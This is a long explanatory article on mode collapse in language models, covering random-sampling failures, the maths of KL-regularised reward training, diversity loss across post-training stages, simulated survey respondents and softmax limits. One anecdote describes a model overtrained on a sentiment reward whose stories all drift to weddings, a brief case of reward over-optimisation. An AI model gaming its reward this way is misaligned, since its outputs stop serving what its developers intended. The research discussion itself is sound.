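A model might fail because it lacks information about the distribution's shape, or because it has that information but can't choose at random. Gu and colleagues separated these causes by putting a new random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt. The model then only has to convert that number into a sample, by finding the value below which that share of the target's probability lies. Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters passed statistical tests on both flat and bell-shaped targets, while the smallest version, with 0.6 billion, failed both.

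They also tried a target with two clear peaks, with 40% of values drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and 60% from a wider one centred on 5. Given the random numbers, Gemini 3.0 Pro produced a histogram that followed both peaks, so it could represent a bimodal target. Without the random numbers, it failed even on a flat distribution and a single bell curve.

This matters when an agent needs to be unpredictable. In another of their experiments, a model guarded four servers and had to inspect one per request, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who has watched the guard will attack the server it inspects least, which succeeds 75% of the time if the guard chooses evenly. Against three recent Gemini models, over 1,024 separate requests each, the attacker succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. Each model had one server that it almost never inspected, although the prompt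 asked for equal probabilities and explained why they mattered.

### The same word from 105 models

Most requests don't mention a distribution. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word replies to prompts such as "Name a tree". The October version has 96 prompts, which each model answered eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In the median category, the top answer made up 58% of replies. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of replies were "serendipity".

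These answers aren't mistakes, since an oak is a tree and the prompts don't ask for a random choice. Deciding whether any answers are missing therefore requires a target distribution. Parikh used surveys from around 2004 in which American students listed members of a category, and took each student's first answer. In 18 of the 20 categories that could be compared, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'. The top answer averaged 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students'. Some common human answers were almost absent from the models' replies. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of the students but appeared in only 3 of 828 model replies.

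The two procedures are only loosely comparable, because the students wrote a list and the models gave a single word. Two thirds of the students named the United States as a country, while the models named it twice in 820 replies and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. The models therefore weren't simply exaggerating the students' favourites. They also didn't just repeat the most common words in written English. If they had drawn from the answers in each category in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12% of the replies, but it averaged 63%.

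Models that avoid the favourite tend to agree on a second choice. Among condiment replies other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Asking for something unusual produces a new favourite. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the replies were durian and 34% were rambutan. Asking several assistants, or asking for something different, therefore gives a user little variety.

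### Favourite answers and lost peaks

The failures don't seem to come from training on next-word prediction itself. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on numbers written out in English words, with a known probability for each number. The models learned a wide range of distributions. They failed when the probabilities depended on properties of the numbers that the wording doesn't reveal, and they were biased towards numbers that often occur inside other numbers, as "five" occurs inside "twenty-five". The study shows that a language model's probabilities can match a distribution it learned from many examples, but not that a chatbot can adjust its probabilities to match one described in a prompt.

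Assistant training seems to make models worse at drawing from a known distribution. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit and measured the probability assigned to each one. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave every digit between 5% and 14%, while the assistant-trained version put 66% on a single digit.

Models do poorly even on targets with one peak, which is evidence against the idea that they specifically prefer such distributions. They also add peaks to targets that have none. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, 50 times per question, and found cases in which one option received 97% of the choices instead of 25%. The favourite can also depend on the order of the options. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, a model choosing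 among five game controls favoured "up", but when they listed the same controls in a different order it favoured "left" and "right".

Some models produced two peaks where the target distribution had one. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B for draws from a standard normal distribution, its answers clustered around half a standard deviation above and below the mean, and too few fell near the mean.

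The evidence therefore suggests a general failure to randomise: models return to a few favourite answers whatever the shape of the target distribution. Minority modes are underrepresented as a result, because the favourite is often the most likely answer, as with the 70/30 coin. Models could also have a separate preference for one peak. Testing for that would require pairs of targets that differ only in their number of peaks. It would also require counting the answers that fall in the smaller peak, because a model that never produced a 10% mode would usually still pass KS@100.

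## Why preference training concentrates a model's answers

Assistant training made Qwen3-8B worse at choosing random digits, and users of OpenAI's models had noticed a similar change in 2022. Preference training seemed the obvious cause, since it rewards outputs that people prefer or that a model predicts they will prefer.

### An early case and a mistaken cause

In a forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a researcher writing as Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which had further training in following instructions. Text-davinci-002's answer to "are bugs real?" was almost always that there is no one answer to the question, often with more than 99% probability on each successive word. When the models were asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly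 favoured 97.

Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the answers soon turned into nonsense. A higher temperature raises the probability of all unlikely words, so nonsensical words make the text incoherent before the sensible alternatives become common. When Janus changed a few words partway through an answer, the model usually incorporated the change and then returned to the same conclusion.

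Janus's original title for the post attributed the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train the language model to score highly on it. Janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002 and added a correction. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had given the top mark. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), reported that text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, generally did not show the problem. An addition to that post cited contrary evidence from GPT-4's technical report, which showed that RLHF had made that model's probabilities more concentrated.

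So the 2022 observations can't be evidence about RLHF, but they may still be evidence about the effect of rater preferences, because training on top-rated outputs also selects for what raters like.

### The optimum of reward training

Developers usually don't maximise reward alone, because a model trained that way can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Paul Christiano told Janus about a model at OpenAI that colleagues had accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and whose stories all ended up at a wedding party. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model as it was before reward-based training. Training then looks for the distribution π over answers y that maximises

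average reward R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model's distribution and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over answers drawn from π.

To find the maximum, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability ε from answer b to answer a. The average reward changes by ε · [R(a) − R(b)]. The penalty changes by ε · β times the difference between ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] and ln[π(b)/π_ref(b)]. At the optimum no such move helps, so R(y) − β · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

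π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β )

and dividing the result for one answer by the result for another gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = [ π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ] · exp( [R(a) − R(b)]/β )

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows how this optimum, which researchers had known for years, reduces variety. The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one ends up e times (about 2.7 times) as likely at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, it ends up e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely. At that value, a reward model that slightly prefers one good joke to another is enough to all but eliminate the second.

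Equal rewards don't help a minority answer either, because the exponential becomes 1 and the two answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Suppose that model gives two correct answers to a problem with probabilities of 7% and 3%, and a wrong answer the other 90% of the time. Training that eliminates the wrong answer raises the correct ones to 70% and 30%. The minority answer becomes more common, but the ratio stays at 7 to 3 for every value of β. If the ratio had been 99 to 1, the rarer answer would stay at 1% of correct answers. Some researchers had hoped to preserve variety by swapping π and π_ref in the penalty. This changes the optimum, but equally rewarded answers still keep their original ratio.

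A rare answer can become more likely than a common one only if its reward is higher. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, an answer with a reward of 1.0 was initially 6.7 times less likely than one with a reward of 0.75. The formula predicts that the higher-reward answer becomes more likely once β falls below about 0.13, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

### Raters who like familiar text

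Two answers of equal quality may not get equal rewards. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this affects the ratings on which reward models train. They call it typicality bias and write the reward as

R(y) = R_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y)

Here R_true is the answer's actual quality, the base model's probability π_ref stands in for how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

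π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp( R_true(y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the probability of a common answer relative to an equally good but rarer one.

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

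With α = 0.57 and an illustrative β of 0.1, γ is 6.7. A 70/30 split between two equally good answers has odds of 7 to 3. Raising those odds to the power 6.7 gives about 292 to 1, which is a split of about 99.7/0.3.

That example suits one-word answers better than long ones. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the bias is divided by the answer's length. For two answers of 100 tokens each, γ would then be only about 1.06, and a 70/30 split would become 71/29. The estimate of α may also partly reflect real quality, because a helpful answer needs to be clear as well as correct, and clear text may be more predictable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the bias exists, but much weaker evidence for how far it narrows a chatbot's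 answers.

### Nonzero but too rare to see

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write faulty reasoning steps and another to catch them. They argue that neither model can collapse because the penalty keeps the probability of every action above zero.

The premise is correct, since an exponential is never zero and any answer the reference model could give remains possible. But standard language models give some probability to every possible text before and after training, so by this definition none of them could collapse. Users and testers need to know whether the answer turns up. In the 70/30 example, ten samples from the reference model would almost certainly include the minority answer. After training, a tester who drew 100 samples would miss it 71% of the time. In practice, an answer that is e¹⁰⁰ times rarer than its rival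 will never turn up.

### Losing answers on the way to the optimum

Real training can lose more variety than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 and rewarded both answers equally. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. But in all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, across a range of β values, the model gave only one number by the end of training. Most runs settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula can't explain the runs that settled on 2.

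*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) offers one explanation for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. As β shrinks, the ideal optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers in their old proportions. A real network may not be able to represent that distribution exactly, so training can only approximate it. In a toy example, one approximation is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers close to their old proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. When β is small enough, the second scores better on the training objective, because the gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety.

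Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on maximising average reward in the first place. They analyse a model that chooses between outcomes and climbs the gradient of its average reward, with no penalty. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average, then over training time t

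d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ

The probabilities appear on the right because the model learns about an outcome only as often as it produces that outcome. When two outcomes are equally rewarded, the more common one gets the larger update, which makes it even more common.

In the earlier example, the model began with two correct answers at 7% and 3% and a wrong answer at 90%. According to the equation, by the time the model is right 90% of the time, the correct answers are at about 83% and 7%. If they had kept their original ratio, they would be at 63% and 27%. Their ratio changes more slowly as errors disappear, and it would not change at all if every possible answer earned the same reward.

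Sinha and colleagues also tested this on a grid where two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and seven to the other. The model found both early in training, but by the end it went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time.

Adding the penalty changes the objective and gives it the optimum derived above, so their claim that collapse is inevitable under this objective, whatever the penalty, is too strong. Their argument applies most directly to training without a penalty, which some developers now prefer. It may also explain the runs that settled on a single number, if the penalty was too weak to undo the early drift before training ended.

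### Which stage of training loses the variety

Reward training is only one of several stages between a base model and a chatbot. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Many then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after each stage in Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

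| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety in both chatbots' answers. Its effect was largest in Think, which was trained on example answers from just two other models. The DPO stage, which is preference training in the narrow sense, accounts for about a third of the loss in Instruct and very little in Think.

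The RL-Zero result also counts against the idea that maximising reward always destroys variety, though some of the 15 tasks, such as story writing, had no matching reward in RL-Zero's training. On school maths problems, where the reward did apply, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity in the reinforcement learning stage alone.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but only 38% remained on programming problems. Fine-tuning also doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start with more variety than their target, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring models closer to the target by either increasing or reducing their variety.

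Preference optimisation can also collapse for reasons unrelated to raters' tastes. *ECHO* (2026) traces some failures to a shift, shared by preferred and rejected answers, in the network's final internal state. Training compares the two kinds of answer, so a shift common to both has little effect on the comparison and can grow until one token crowds out the rest. Developers could easily miss this, because across runs the models that were better at ranking unseen pairs of answers tended to get worse marks from an outside judge for their own writing (correlation −0.78).

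### Changing the reward

If the optimum is the problem, developers can change the reward so that the optimum is more varied. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks one good answer z that the reference model finds likely, and gives every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

R(z) + β · [ ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) ]

Rarer answers get larger bonuses. At the optimum, the bonus exactly cancels π_ref(y), so all answers above the threshold become equally likely.

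On the task with two correct numbers, many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The results for a small chatbot were more mixed. The better of two versions of MARA averaged 4.62 distinct answers per prompt, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, and 4.01 before training. It also scored higher than GRPO on a separate reward model. But the average difference in meaning between its answers was the same as with GRPO, and lower than before training.

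Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current group of samples, which they call inverse probability scaling. This cancels the advantage that common outcomes get from being tried more often, and training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. They tested it on puzzles with a known list of valid solutions and measured the share of that list that the trained model found:

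| Type of puzzle | Ordinary GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The method needs a way to recognise when two answers are the same, and enough samples to count them. With groups of four samples, it found only 17.6% of the causal graphs. Even in a group of 16, an answer with a probability of 1% appears about 15% of the time, and training can't reward an answer that the model didn't produce.

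Both methods make equally rewarded answers equally common. That is useful in a search for new molecules, one of the applications both groups tested. It would be wrong when the target distribution is uneven, such as the answers of a population that splits 70/30 on some question.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that needs no training. The user asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of just one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model still gives its most typical response, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set.

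They tested the method on poems with Tulu 3, another open model family with published checkpoints. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, the model after DPO kept 66.8% of the base model's score.

Part of the gain comes from asking for a list, as it did with random numbers. People rated the variety of the outputs from 1 to 4. For jokes, the average was 1.83 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with a list that stated probabilities, so the probabilities added little. For stories, the plain list barely changed the average, from 2.74 to 2.76, but adding probabilities raised it to 3.06.

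More varied answers could be new ones rather than a return of the base model's own modes. An experiment with US states gives better evidence that those modes return. When asked directly to name a state, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When asked for a distribution, Claude Sonnet 4 gave probabilities that closely matched each state's frequency in a large collection of web text used for pretraining. The model had retained information about the less common states that its direct answers didn't show.

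Karouzos and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that changes made after training can't fix the loss of diversity. Their main evidence is that stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning brought back almost no variety. But asking a model for several answers is a different change, and it can restore variety even when stopping the written reasoning does not. The third of Tulu's diversity that verbalized sampling did not bring back may be gone, or another prompt may recover it.

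A mode that is absent under one prompt may therefore still be in the model. Janus had already found that text-davinci-002, the model that favoured 97, gave a fairly even spread of numbers when the prompt presented the request as a Python programming session. Repeating the plain question, however many times, would not have revealed that spread.

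## Simulated survey respondents and divided opinion

Some researchers and companies now use language models in place of survey respondents, a method called silicon sampling. They give a model a demographic profile, such as a married 45-year-old woman with a degree, and tell it to answer the survey as that person. Hundreds of profiles form a simulated population, whose answers researchers can compare with those of real people. The target is the distribution of human opinion, which on some questions splits into two camps with few people in between.

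### How much disagreement survives

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) simulated the 2,012 people in Singapore's part of the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They gave GPT-5.4 14 facts about each person, including age, religion and job, and had it answer 27 questions 30 times per person. The average answers were moderately close to the real ones, typically off by about 0.4 standard deviations, but the spread was much too small. The simulated standard deviation averaged 24% of the real one when the model answered a few questions at a time and 23% when it answered them all at once.

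On eight questions, every simulated person gave the same answer. One of these asked how justifiable it is to claim government benefits without being entitled to them, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Every simulated person answered 1. Real people averaged 2.51, so at least a sixth of them answered above 1.

For the other questions, the loss is probably smaller than the published figures suggest. On fare dodging, the simulated answers averaged 1.44 with a reported standard deviation of 0.38, but whole-number answers with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.50. Lam and colleagues may have averaged each person's 30 answers before measuring the spread, which would remove the variation between runs.

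The main exception was homosexuality, where the two procedures kept 70% and 66% of the real standard deviation. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model reflects homosexuality's status as Singapore's one live moral dispute. But real answers about the death penalty had the same standard deviation, 2.99, and the simulated answers kept less than a quarter of it. Age and religion, which were in every profile, may predict views on homosexuality better than views on the death penalty.

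### A narrower spread or a missing camp

Few studies directly test whether a simulated sample keeps both peaks when opinion is divided. Most report only the spread of answers, and a sample with no peaks can have a more realistic spread than a sample with two. Suppose half a population answers 2 on a ten-point scale and the other half answers 9. A simulated sample split evenly between 4 and 7 keeps two peaks but has only 43% of the real standard deviation. A sample spread evenly from 1 to 10 has 82%, even though it has no peaks.

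Lam and colleagues' eight questions on immigration do allow a check, because they had only three possible answers: disagree (0), hard to say (1) and agree (2). With three answers, the average m and the standard deviation s determine how many people chose each one. For example, the share who agreed is (s² + m² − m)/2. On all eight questions, more real people chose each end than the middle, so opinion had two peaks. On three of them, the simulated sample lost nearly all of one peak:

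| Effect of immigration on Singapore | Real people who disagreed | Found it hard to say | Agreed | Simulated people who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills important job vacancies | 29% | 19% | 53% | under 1% |
| Strengthens cultural diversity | 30% | 20% | 50% | 5% at most |
| Offers people from poor countries a better living | 19% | 15% | 67% | none |

This is mode dropping, or close to it, and the missing camps are not small.

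Models can also produce two peaks where people don't. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), models rated the sentiment of city scenes. When they answered as people described in profiles, 77.8% of their ratings were at the positive or negative extreme, compared with 35.3% of human ratings. The profiles raised the models' share from about 65%.

### Exaggerated parties

Simulated survey respondents can vary too little within each political party and differ too much between parties. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) simulated respondents to three American surveys, naming each person's party in the profile. Depending on the model and survey, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, while the standard deviation within each party was 41% to 91% of the real one. The newest model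 tested, GPT-6.1-Sol, exaggerated the gap the most and understated the variation within parties the most.

Errors of that size can change the shape of the whole distribution. Suppose two equally large parties have average answers 0.7 within-party standard deviations apart. Their combined answers form a single peak, because two peaks would require a gap of more than 2. Now widen the gap by GPT-6.1-Sol's factor of 2.23 and shrink the spread within each party to 41% of its real size. The gap becomes 3.8 within-party standard deviations, which produces two clear peaks. The overall standard deviation is still 83% of the real one, so a researcher who checked only that number would think the simulation was fairly good, even though it loses the people who disagree with their own party.

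The usual remedies are a higher temperature, an instruction to avoid stereotypes or a longer life story for each simulated person. Bang and colleagues found that these make simulated people follow the party line less, but mostly by making each person answer more randomly. When real people answered the same questions again ten days later, their answers were about two to three times as consistent as those of one model's simulated people with these remedies. Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person fixed traits, including how interested they are in politics and which issues they disagree with their party on. This brought consistency to 95% of the human level, although the links between answers to different questions were still less accurate than those in a second sample of real people.

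### Subgroups that agree too much

In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) looked at much smaller groups. They sorted respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large political survey, into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion. They compared each group's answers on abortion and unauthorised immigrants with the probabilities that GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models gave to each answer.

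On abortion, more than 95% of responses were the same in 40% of the real groups. Responses were this uniform in 80% of the groups simulated by GPT-4 and the largest Llama, but in only 40% and 30% of those simulated by the two smaller Llamas. On immigration, they were this uniform in 30% of the real groups and in nearly 100% of the simulated groups for every model except the smallest.

Small group sizes make the real groups look more unanimous than they are. About 6,475 people fall into 395 groups, so many groups are tiny, and a group with one person is always unanimous. On average, 77% of a group gave its most common answer on abortion when every group counted equally, but 56% did when larger groups counted for more. The models therefore probably exaggerate agreement by more than these figures suggest.

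Adding detail to the profiles changed GPT-4's most common answer about abortion. When GPT-4 received only a person's sex, its most common answer was that abortion should always be allowed. When it also received race, education and religion, its most common answer across the groups was that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About half of the real respondents chose the first answer and 23% chose the second.

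Li and colleagues suggest that models favour the majority answer because it is the best guess about a stranger. In a group that splits 60/40, always giving the majority answer matches a random member's answer 60% of the time, while answering in proportion matches 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But ordinary next-word training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, not by whether its answer matched. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true shares.

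A more likely cause is later training, which also narrows other kinds of answer. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their assistant versions on 59 questions about the economy. To match the real distribution, 25% to 27% of the base models' simulated answers would have to change, compared with 37% to 46% of the assistants'. Choosing among the four options at random would have given 27%, a closer match than any of the assistants achieved. The assistants also roughly doubled the differences between demographic groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

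When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the models to state the percentages directly, two of the three assistants did better than their base versions, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of only 14%. An assistant can therefore estimate fairly well how many people hold a minority view but still hardly ever express that view when it simulates those people.

*SimBench* (2025) found that assistant training improved simulations of human answers when most people agreed, but worsened them when answers were widely spread. This result covers any wide spread of answers, not only a split into two camps.

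### A smaller loss in Taiwan

In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much less narrowing. They gave three models a person's real answers to 28 questions from a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict that person's answers to 14 others. On average, the standard deviation of the predictions was 0.84 and 0.85 times that of the real answers for two of the models, and 0.67 times for the third. The ratio was 0.72 for a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, after training on about 960 people from the same survey.

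Narrowing is therefore not unique to language models. Any method that predicts each person's most likely answer from partial information will tend to give rare answers less often than people do. But Ku and colleagues' prompts also included the overall distribution of answers in the population, so the models had far more information than a demographic profile.

A good ratio also doesn't show that a model has predicted each person's answer correctly. The survey's most divisive question asked for a position between independence (0) and unification with China (10). Two of the models spread the answers too widely, with ratios of 1.12 and 1.24. On average, the three models gave a person's exact answer 23% of the time, compared with 56% for the random forest.

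### Matching every question but not the people

A simulated sample can match the real distribution of answers to every question and still misrepresent how individual people's answers combine. Suppose half a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. If half the simulated respondents answer yes then no, and the other half no then yes, the sample has the correct 50/50 split on each question, but none of its respondents gives the same pair of answers as anyone in the real population.

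Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a score that detects this, the respondent coverage gap. For each real person, they find the simulated person with the most similar set of answers and measure the distance between the two. They take the 95th percentile of these distances and divide it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours:

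respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(real → simulated) / d₉₅(real → other real)

A score of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as another sample of real people would. Higher scores mean that some real people have no close counterpart. Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on 100 questions from each of two American surveys:

| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | Election survey |
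|---|---|---|
| A separate sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Language models, corrected to match each question | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Language models, uncorrected | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

The uncorrected language models covered real people less well than a method that ignores every connection between a person's answers. The two statistical methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people the methods were meant to cover. But giving the language models the correct answer shares for each question closed only part of the gap.

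Simulating more people didn't close the gap either. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three of the language models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13, while independent draws reached 1.00.

Checking how answers to different questions are related helps only if the check tracks each individual's answers across questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compares how the average answers of different subgroups rise and fall together from question to question. Kumagae and Kaneko proved that their version of this score stays the same if the answers to each question are shuffled among the members of a subgroup, which preserves the subgroup's averages but mixes up each individual's combination of answers.

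The coverage gap can also miss small modes. Because it uses the 95th percentile, a group that makes up 2% or 3% of the population can disappear with little effect on the score.

In some simulated samples, nobody chooses certain answers. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) gave simulated panels of up to 500 members questions that let people tick several options. Across 11 combinations of model and question, 66 of the 128 options were ticked by nobody in the panel. With two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. The 500 simulated people shared as few as 57 distinct profiles, but even among 57 independent people with a 22% chance each of having visited, the probability that none had would be less than one in a million.

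A missing answer may barely affect the usual score, the average error per option, because leaving out an option that 3% of people choose adds only 3 points of error on that option. When Doudkin asked the same simulated people for the probability of each option, every option got more than zero, but this is a weak test because any probability above zero passes. Asking a model directly for the population's percentages, without simulated people, gave an average error of 6.3 points, against 12.4 for the panels. A good match with published percentages is therefore no evidence that a model can simulate individuals.

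### When simulated users test a chatbot

Developers also test chatbots and agents by having language models play the users, such as customers who ask a support agent for a refund. If the simulated users are too alike, the test will miss failures that only unusual users trigger.

Suppose an agent fails in half of its conversations with people who change their minds partway through, and such people make up 5% of real users. A test with 200 simulated users would miss the problem less than 1% of the time if 5% of them also changed their minds, but 61% of the time if only 0.5% did. If none did, the test would always miss the problem, however many conversations the developer ran.

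The survey results don't show how often this happens. Doudkin points out that survey panels answer fixed questions, whereas simulated users in agent tests have goals and a memory of the conversation, so the failure rates may differ. But Doudkin also cites two 2026 studies in which differences between simulated and real users affected the results of agent tests.

Varying the users' demographic profiles may not be enough to produce different opinions. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* that models tend to keep the same viewpoint whatever the profile. Profiles can also fail to produce unusual behaviour. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), simulated shoppers reproduced people's broad preferences among instant noodles under different promotions, but not the variation or extremes in how many packs people bought.

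A developer can instead take the share of each kind of user from real data and write the behaviour into the profiles, so that 5% of the simulated customers are explicitly told to change their minds. The test then includes the right number of unusual users, but the model may still play them as caricatures, as it did when Bang and colleagues named a party. Developers therefore need to compare the simulated conversations with real ones from the same kind of user.

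## Classifiers, hidden subgroups and split judgements

A simulated population gives hundreds of answers to one question, but a classifier usually gives one output per input. Whether that output can describe a divided population depends on its form and on how training measures error.

### One number or several

Suppose a model predicts how offensive people will find a comment on a ten-point scale. Half of them would answer 2 and the other half 9. If training penalises squared error, the best prediction is the value of a that minimises

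½(2 − a)² + ½(9 − a)²

The derivative is 2a − 11, so the minimum is at a = 5.5, a rating that nobody gave. Minimising squared error always gives the average, however far apart the groups are. Minimising absolute error gives the median, which leaves out the smaller group. If 60% of people answer 2 and 40% answer 9, the best prediction is 2.

For yes-or-no questions, the average fully describes how the answers split. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, an average of 0.6 means that 60% of the answers were yes.

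A classifier that gives a probability for each label can also express a 60/40 split, even if the labels have nothing in common. The minority label is usually lost when software keeps only the most likely one. If the classifier gives the same 60/40 split on every input, the 40% label never appears in the results.

### One vector and two words

A language model is itself a classifier whose labels are the tens of thousands of possible next words. Its last layer holds one list of numbers, the hidden vector h, and a fixed vector w for each word. A word's score is the dot product h · w, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total to get probabilities. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that when the hidden vector has too few entries relative to the variety of the language, this layer can't reproduce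 every next-word distribution.

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, worked out what this means for distributions with two peaks. In their example, a jester is deciding whether to bow to a woman or a king, so the next word should be one of those two. But word vectors tend to form parallelograms, in which king + woman = queen + man. For any h, the scores then add up in the same way, and exponentiating them gives

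P(king) · P(woman) = P(queen) · P(man)

If king should have 60% and woman 40%, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is zero, so no hidden vector gives these probabilities. To keep king and woman in a ratio of 60 to 40, the model would have to give queen and man a combined 49% of the probability. If it puts 90% on king instead, woman can have at most about 0.3%.

Real word vectors form only approximate parallelograms, so the limit is less strict in practice. Chang and McCallum tested the limit by training GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, on sentences that mention two related words and end with one of them. For the last word of a sentence about preferring either Paris or Germany, the standard model gave Paris a probability of 89.3%, France 4.5% and Germany 3.3%. A version with several hidden vectors gave Paris 54.4% and Germany 38.9%. The extra vectors helped most when the two words were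 at opposite corners of a parallelogram, as expected from the geometry. On ordinary web text, they reduced perplexity (roughly, the number of words the model is choosing between) by only about 2%.

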